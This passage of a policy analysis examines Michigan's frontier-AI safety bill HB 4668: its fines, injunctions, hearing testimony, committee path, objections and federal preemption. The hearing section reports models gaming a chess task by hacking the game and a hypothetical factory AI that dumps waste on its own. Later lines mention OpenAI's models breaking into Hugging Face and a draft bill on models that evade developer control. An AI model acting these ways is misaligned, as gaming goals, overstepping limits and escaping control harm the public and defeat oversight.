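The Illinois Senate's text protects fewer people but more kinds of reports. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who found evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on other laws. But it protects reports of any violation of the act, and reports to managers with authority to investigate. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act would have fined developers up to $10,000 for each employee they retaliated against, with the money going to the employee, whereas Michigan's $500 fine would go to the state's general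 fund.

### Fines and court orders

Section 13 would let the attorney general sue a large developer that violated the requirements for protocols and transparency reports (section 7) or audits (section 9). The court could impose a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation. It could also order the developer to comply, or formally declare what the law requires. In choosing a remedy, the court could consider how severe the violation was and whether it caused, or could have caused, a critical risk to materialize.

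The bill gives a right to sue only to employees who allege retaliation. A customer or competitor who noticed that a company had broken its protocol could only complain to the attorney general, and the bill does not require the attorney general to act. Victims of a disaster would have to sue under other laws.

A developer that misses two transparency reports and one audit could be fined up to $3 million if each counts as a separate violation. Since the bill covers only companies with at least $100 million of computing in a year, the fine would be at most 3% of the value of that computing. A company that would rather keep its test results private might be willing to pay the fine.

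The total could be quite different, because the bill doesn't define a "violation". The developer could argue that the two missed reports were a single lapse, which would reduce the maximum to $2 million. The attorney general could argue that every day of delay was a new violation, so one report published 60 days late could cost $60 million. The daily reading seems less likely, since legislatures usually say so when they want fines to build up by the day. The Illinois Senate's text, for example, sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a required disclosure statement.

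A similar problem arises if a company breaks the same promise repeatedly. If its protocol requires a security check before every release and the company skips it for ten models, a court would have to decide whether the company committed one violation or ten.

Other states' fines are in the same range. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and New York's final RAISE Act has the same limits. The early version of New York's act had limits ten times as high. The table compares the maximum fines for three violations, assuming each counts separately and the second and third count as later violations.

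| Law or bill | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| New York RAISE Act, early version | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |

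A court order is probably a more serious threat than the fines to a company that can easily afford them. A judge could order the developer to publish the missing reports and hire an auditor, and could hold it in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

The attorney general could also seek an injunction if a developer's activities "present an imminent critical risk", without having to prove that the developer had violated anything. For example, if a company fully complied with a reckless protocol and was about to release a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the release. Nothing else in the bill would let the state act directly against a danger that a developer's own protocol allowed.

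The phrase "imminent critical risk" is ambiguous because a critical risk is already a risk of future harm. It could mean that the risk is about to arise or that the disaster itself is about to happen. Under the second reading, the attorney general might have to wait until someone was close to using the model in an attack.

The attorney general would also need evidence quickly. The bill provides no staff to test models and does not require developers to announce a release in advance, so a warning would probably have to come from an employee. If the developer had already published the model's parameters, an injunction could stop it from distributing more copies but could not recover those already downloaded.

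## Progress through the Michigan House and the arguments over the bill

The House Judiciary Committee heard arguments for House Bill 4668 almost as soon as Lightner introduced it. The bill then moved between committees, and there is no sign that it reached a vote on passage in the full House.

### The Judiciary Committee hearing

Two witnesses from AI safety groups testified for the bill: Andrew Doris, a senior policy analyst at the Secure AI Project in Washington, and Daniel Kroth, a Michigan native and senior researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment.

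Doris argued that the state had little time. In Michigan Advance, Nichols reported Doris saying at the hearing that ChatGPT couldn't reliably do simple math a few years earlier, while AI was now winning math competitions. The same ability could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Doris said the largest companies already had safety protocols, but growing competition made it important to stop them from cutting corners.

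Kroth talked about models that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. Some advanced models, when told to win at chess, will hack the game to delete pieces or make their opponent forfeit. Kroth called this "almost funny", but said it would be much less so in healthcare or industrial control systems. He also described a model that runs a factory and decides, without human direction, to save money by dumping toxic waste in a river.

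Neither example is necessarily a critical risk under the bill. Cheating at chess injures no one, though developers should look for that kind of behavior when testing whether a model could evade control. Dumping the waste would probably be a crime if a person did it deliberately, so it could be the kind of incident the bill covers. But a spill that made 40 people seriously ill would be too small to count unless it did more than $1 billion in damage.

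Rep. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth replied that the company that created it "can be held accountable", according to MIRS. HB 4668 does not make a developer liable for its model's crimes, though other laws may. Rep. Brian BeGole, also a Republican, asked who would police the companies, and Doris pointed to the attorney general's power to seek fines.

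The hearing was probably on Wednesday, June 25, 2025, the day after Lightner introduced the bill, though both news reports give the day only as a Wednesday. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) shows that the committee met that day with all 11 members present, but doesn't list what they discussed. By July 14, *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* had quoted Lightner's remarks from the hearing. The committee also took up the bill on Wednesday, September 10, but BeGole was absent that day and couldn't have asked his question.

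### The companion bill on AI crimes

At the same hearing, Lightner presented House Bill 4667, which is about people who use AI to commit crimes. It would apply to anyone, not only to large developers. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025) describes three new felonies:

- possessing, developing, deploying or modifying an AI system with the intent to use it to commit another crime, with a mandatory eight years in prison;
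- developing, deploying or modifying an AI system and using it to commit or attempt another crime, also with a mandatory eight years;
- designing or distributing an AI system with the intent that someone else use it to commit a crime, with a mandatory four years.

Judges could not suspend these sentences, and prisoners could not get parole during the mandatory term. Lightner gave the example of a scammer who clones a girl's voice and calls her grandmother to ask for money. Prosecutors can already charge the scammer with fraud, but Lightner argued that no state law fully covers the use of AI as a weapon. A scammer sentenced to two years for fraud and also convicted of the second felony would serve eight years for using AI, then the two years for fraud.

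The wording may not fit this example very well. A scammer who pays for an online voice-cloning service hasn't developed or modified an AI system, so prosecutors would have to argue that using the service counts as deploying or possessing one.

Rep. Kelly Breen, a Democrat, worried that the bill was too harsh. She said an eight-year felony "for any crime" could catch someone making prank calls to a bar, like Bart Simpson. The Fiscal Agency's summary supports her reading, since it mentions no minimum level of seriousness for the underlying crime. Lightner replied that the bill was "a starting point".

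Long sentences would also cost the state money. Michigan spent an average of about $46,200 per prisoner in fiscal year 2024, so eight years would cost roughly $370,000 at that rate. Adding one prisoner would cost less, because the average includes fixed costs the state pays anyway.

MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* (2025) lists no further step for the companion bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

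### Committee votes and referrals

HB 4668 took a less direct route through the House than usual. A bill that clears committee normally goes to second reading, when the full House can amend it, and then to third reading, when members vote on whether to pass it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 24, 2025 | Lightner introduces the bill, and it goes to Judiciary |
| September 10, 2025 | Judiciary votes 10-0 to recommend sending it to Communications and Technology, and the House agrees the next day |
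| September 18, 2025 | The House takes it away from Communications and Technology and sends it to Regulatory Reform |
| March 19, 2026 | The bill returns to Communications and Technology |

The 10-0 vote, with six Republicans and four Democrats in favor, only sent the bill to another committee. The Michigan House journal for September 11 records that the Judiciary Committee recommended that a mental health bill "then pass" but made no such recommendation for HB 4668. The vote is weaker evidence of bipartisan support than it looks, because a member who disliked the bill could have voted yes just to let someone else deal with it.

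A week later the House used discharge, a vote of the full House that takes a bill away from a committee. Majority Floor Leader Bryan Posthumus moved to discharge 13 bills from Communications and Technology, one at a time. The House journal for September 18 shows that HB 4668 formally reached second reading, but Posthumus had it sent to Regulatory Reform before the House considered it.

The House probably moved the bill because of a trip by the committee's chair, not because of AI. MIRS's *Greene's Committee Stripped Of Bills For Taking Israel Trip* (2025) reported that the 13 bills moved were all the bills the committee had. The others included plans for a state gold and silver depository and age checks for social media, and the House split the 13 among four committees. The chair, Republican Rep. Jaime Greene, was in Israel that week with a delegation of state legislators. A Republican source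 told MIRS that Speaker Matt Hall had repeatedly warned members not to miss session for trips while the state budget was unfinished.

Posthumus said the speaker's office had asked for the move, but the office did not comment, so there is no official explanation. In July, the House had similarly taken six bills from Rep. Pauline Wendzel's Energy Committee on a day when she missed a vote. Greene connected the two events, joking that there was only room for one woman at a time "in Matt Hall's doghouse".

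The bill also seems to have been sent back with others in March 2026. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* and *Michigan House Bill HB4086* show that two of the other 12 bills returned to Communications and Technology on the same day. Greene was chairing the committee in May, when she testified for her own bill to test generative AI in state agencies, according to Route Fifty's *Artificial intelligence creates a brave new world for state agencies in Michigan* (2026).

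### What happens when the session ends

There is no sign of a hearing or vote on HB 4668 after March 19, 2026, but LegiList's record runs only to late March, so the bill may have moved in committee later. Begay and Jackson reported on December 4 that the House's window for advancing its own bills had effectively closed. If HB 4668 was still in committee then, it had almost no chance of becoming law. Michigan's constitution requires each chamber to have a bill for at least five days before it can become law, which leaves the Senate little time to act on a bill that arrives late.

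HB 4668 could carry over from 2025 to 2026 because both years belong to the same legislative session, but it can't carry over into 2027. *Michigan Legislature running out of time to pass housing bills* (Jackson, 2026) explains that unpassed housing bills would have to start over in 2027, and the same applies to HB 4668. A legislator would have to introduce a new bill, and the 10-0 vote would not count toward its progress.

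The new bill would also need later dates. HB 4668 would have required protocols, transparency reports and audits from January 1, 2026, and that date passed while the bill was in the Regulatory Reform Committee.

### The Michigan Chamber of Commerce's objections

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill when the Judiciary Committee took it up in September. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the group called the bill well-intentioned but "overly burdensome and impractical". It also warned of conflicting state laws and of harm to open-source work, in which developers let others download and modify their software or models.

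Doris had already given the supporters' main answer to the concern about burden, that the largest companies follow safety protocols voluntarily. This is a good answer for the protocols, but the bill would also require a company to publish at least four transparency reports a year, hire an auditor every year and keep detailed test records. The Chamber did not estimate the cost of these requirements. The $100 million threshold does keep the burden off ordinary businesses.

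The Chamber was partly right to warn that the bill would create legal uncertainty for businesses that use open-source tools in good faith. Suppose a Detroit auto supplier downloads a free model that cost its developer $200 million, and spends $30,000 adapting it to read repair manuals. The supplier has spent far too little to be a large developer, at least on the natural reading. But the bill doesn't specify whether someone who modifies a model must also count the computing that went into the original. A sentence excluding that computing would remove most of the uncertainty.

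The bill would affect large developers that release open models more directly, because it doesn't exempt them. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a developer might decide that releasing one wasn't worth the legal risk. Small companies and researchers would then lose access to the model, even though the bill puts no duties on them. Supporters could reply that this is the right result for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the same caution might keep safer models off the market.

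The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has become stronger since the Chamber made it. California had not yet enacted its law on September 11, 2025, and AEI now counts three states with such laws. The laws have a lot in common, and a company could reuse much of its California safety framework in Michigan. But it would still have to work out whether each state's law covers it, and Michigan's audit covers different questions from Illinois's. Supporters at the hearing didn't claim that separate state laws were ideal, and Doris said the Secure AI Project would support the same bill at the federal level.

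### The Mackinac Center's objections

The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, argued more broadly against both of Lightner's bills, predicting that they would drive AI development out of Michigan, "likely to China or other Asian economies".

HB 4668 would give developers little reason to leave Michigan, because it isn't limited to developers based there. A company that moved from Ann Arbor to Ohio but kept its Michigan customers would probably have the same duties. To avoid the law, it might have to stop serving Michigan. That would hurt the state's residents and businesses, but it is a different harm from the one the center predicted.

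In his testimony, Kroth answered the related charge that the bills ignore innovation. He expected AI to strengthen Michigan's agriculture and manufacturing, and argued that guardrails would help manage its dangers while letting residents enjoy its benefits. That is a reasonable aim, but neither he nor the center offered evidence of how a law like this affects investment.

The center also warned that lawyers would profit from class actions over violations of HB 4668, even when nobody had been harmed. The bill allows penalties without harm because its purpose is to prevent disasters, but it authorizes private lawsuits only by employees who allege retaliation. A lawyer might still cite a protocol violation as evidence in a negligence case, but the plaintiff would have to show harm.

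Some of the center's strongest points are about the companion bill, HB 4667. It argued that the bill defines AI so broadly that sorting a spreadsheet would qualify, and that a small-business owner could face eight extra years for a minor offense. The definition is very broad, covering machine-based systems that "can process data". It excludes "AI-adjacent technologies", but the exclusion is hard to follow and might not cover a spreadsheet. The owner would still have to use the spreadsheet for a crime, or intend to, so keeping ordinary customer records in Excel would not be enough, though using Excel to plan a tax fraud might be.

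The center's complaint that the bills punish things that are already illegal also applies more to HB 4667 than to HB 4668. Fraud is a crime with or without AI, and Lightner answered that using AI to commit a crime deserves a separate penalty. HB 4668 mostly creates new duties, and before the recent state laws a developer that skipped its own safety tests was not necessarily breaking any law.

### State or federal regulation

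Breen asked at the hearing whether the bill might conflict with federal law, because the Trump administration had signaled that it didn't want states to regulate AI. Doris replied that Congress had been "pretty slow" and that many of the risks were already here, which suggested that Michigan should act without waiting for Congress or a disaster.

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In May 2025, a month before the hearing, a US House committee added a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a federal budget bill. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, joined a coalition of state and territory attorneys general opposing the ban. In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025), she called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to strip states of the power to act, especially without federal protections.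 The Senate rejected the effort 99-1, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

That November, lawmakers again considered a ban on state AI laws, this time as part of a military funding bill and with President Trump's support. Nessel opposed it again, as The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law ban* (2025) reported. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a state can keep enforcing its law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

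By September 2026, Nessel and 25 other attorneys general were asking Congress to regulate AI. They cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and called for quick federal legislation that would preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to The Alpena News' *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). This is consistent with Nessel's earlier objection, which was to blocking state laws and not to having federal ones. The Chamber, by contrast, wanted federal legislation to replace separate state rules. Nessel's statements were about federal policy and were not endorsements of HB 4668.

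Congress appears not to have passed a general ban on state AI laws as of early December 2026, but several proposals could affect them. In June, US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a framework for federal regulation. Trahan hoped for action within the year but wouldn't predict how long it would take, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were debating a bill in September that would make AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm.

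Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) described a power to block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. An attack that threatened 70 people could meet that test, but HB 4668 would cover it only if the expected damage was large enough, because the Michigan bill's casualty threshold is more than 100 people. The draft also covers harm from a model that evades its developer's control, which HB 4668 does not treat as a separate kind of disaster.

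If Michigan's bill were reintroduced and passed, its effect would depend on the wording of any federal law. A ban like the one proposed in 2025 would make the whole law unenforceable for ten years. A narrower federal law might override only state rules on safety plans and testing, and leave the whistleblower protections in place. If Congress set minimum standards and let states go further, as Nessel wants, Michigan could keep its yearly audits even if federal law didn't require them.
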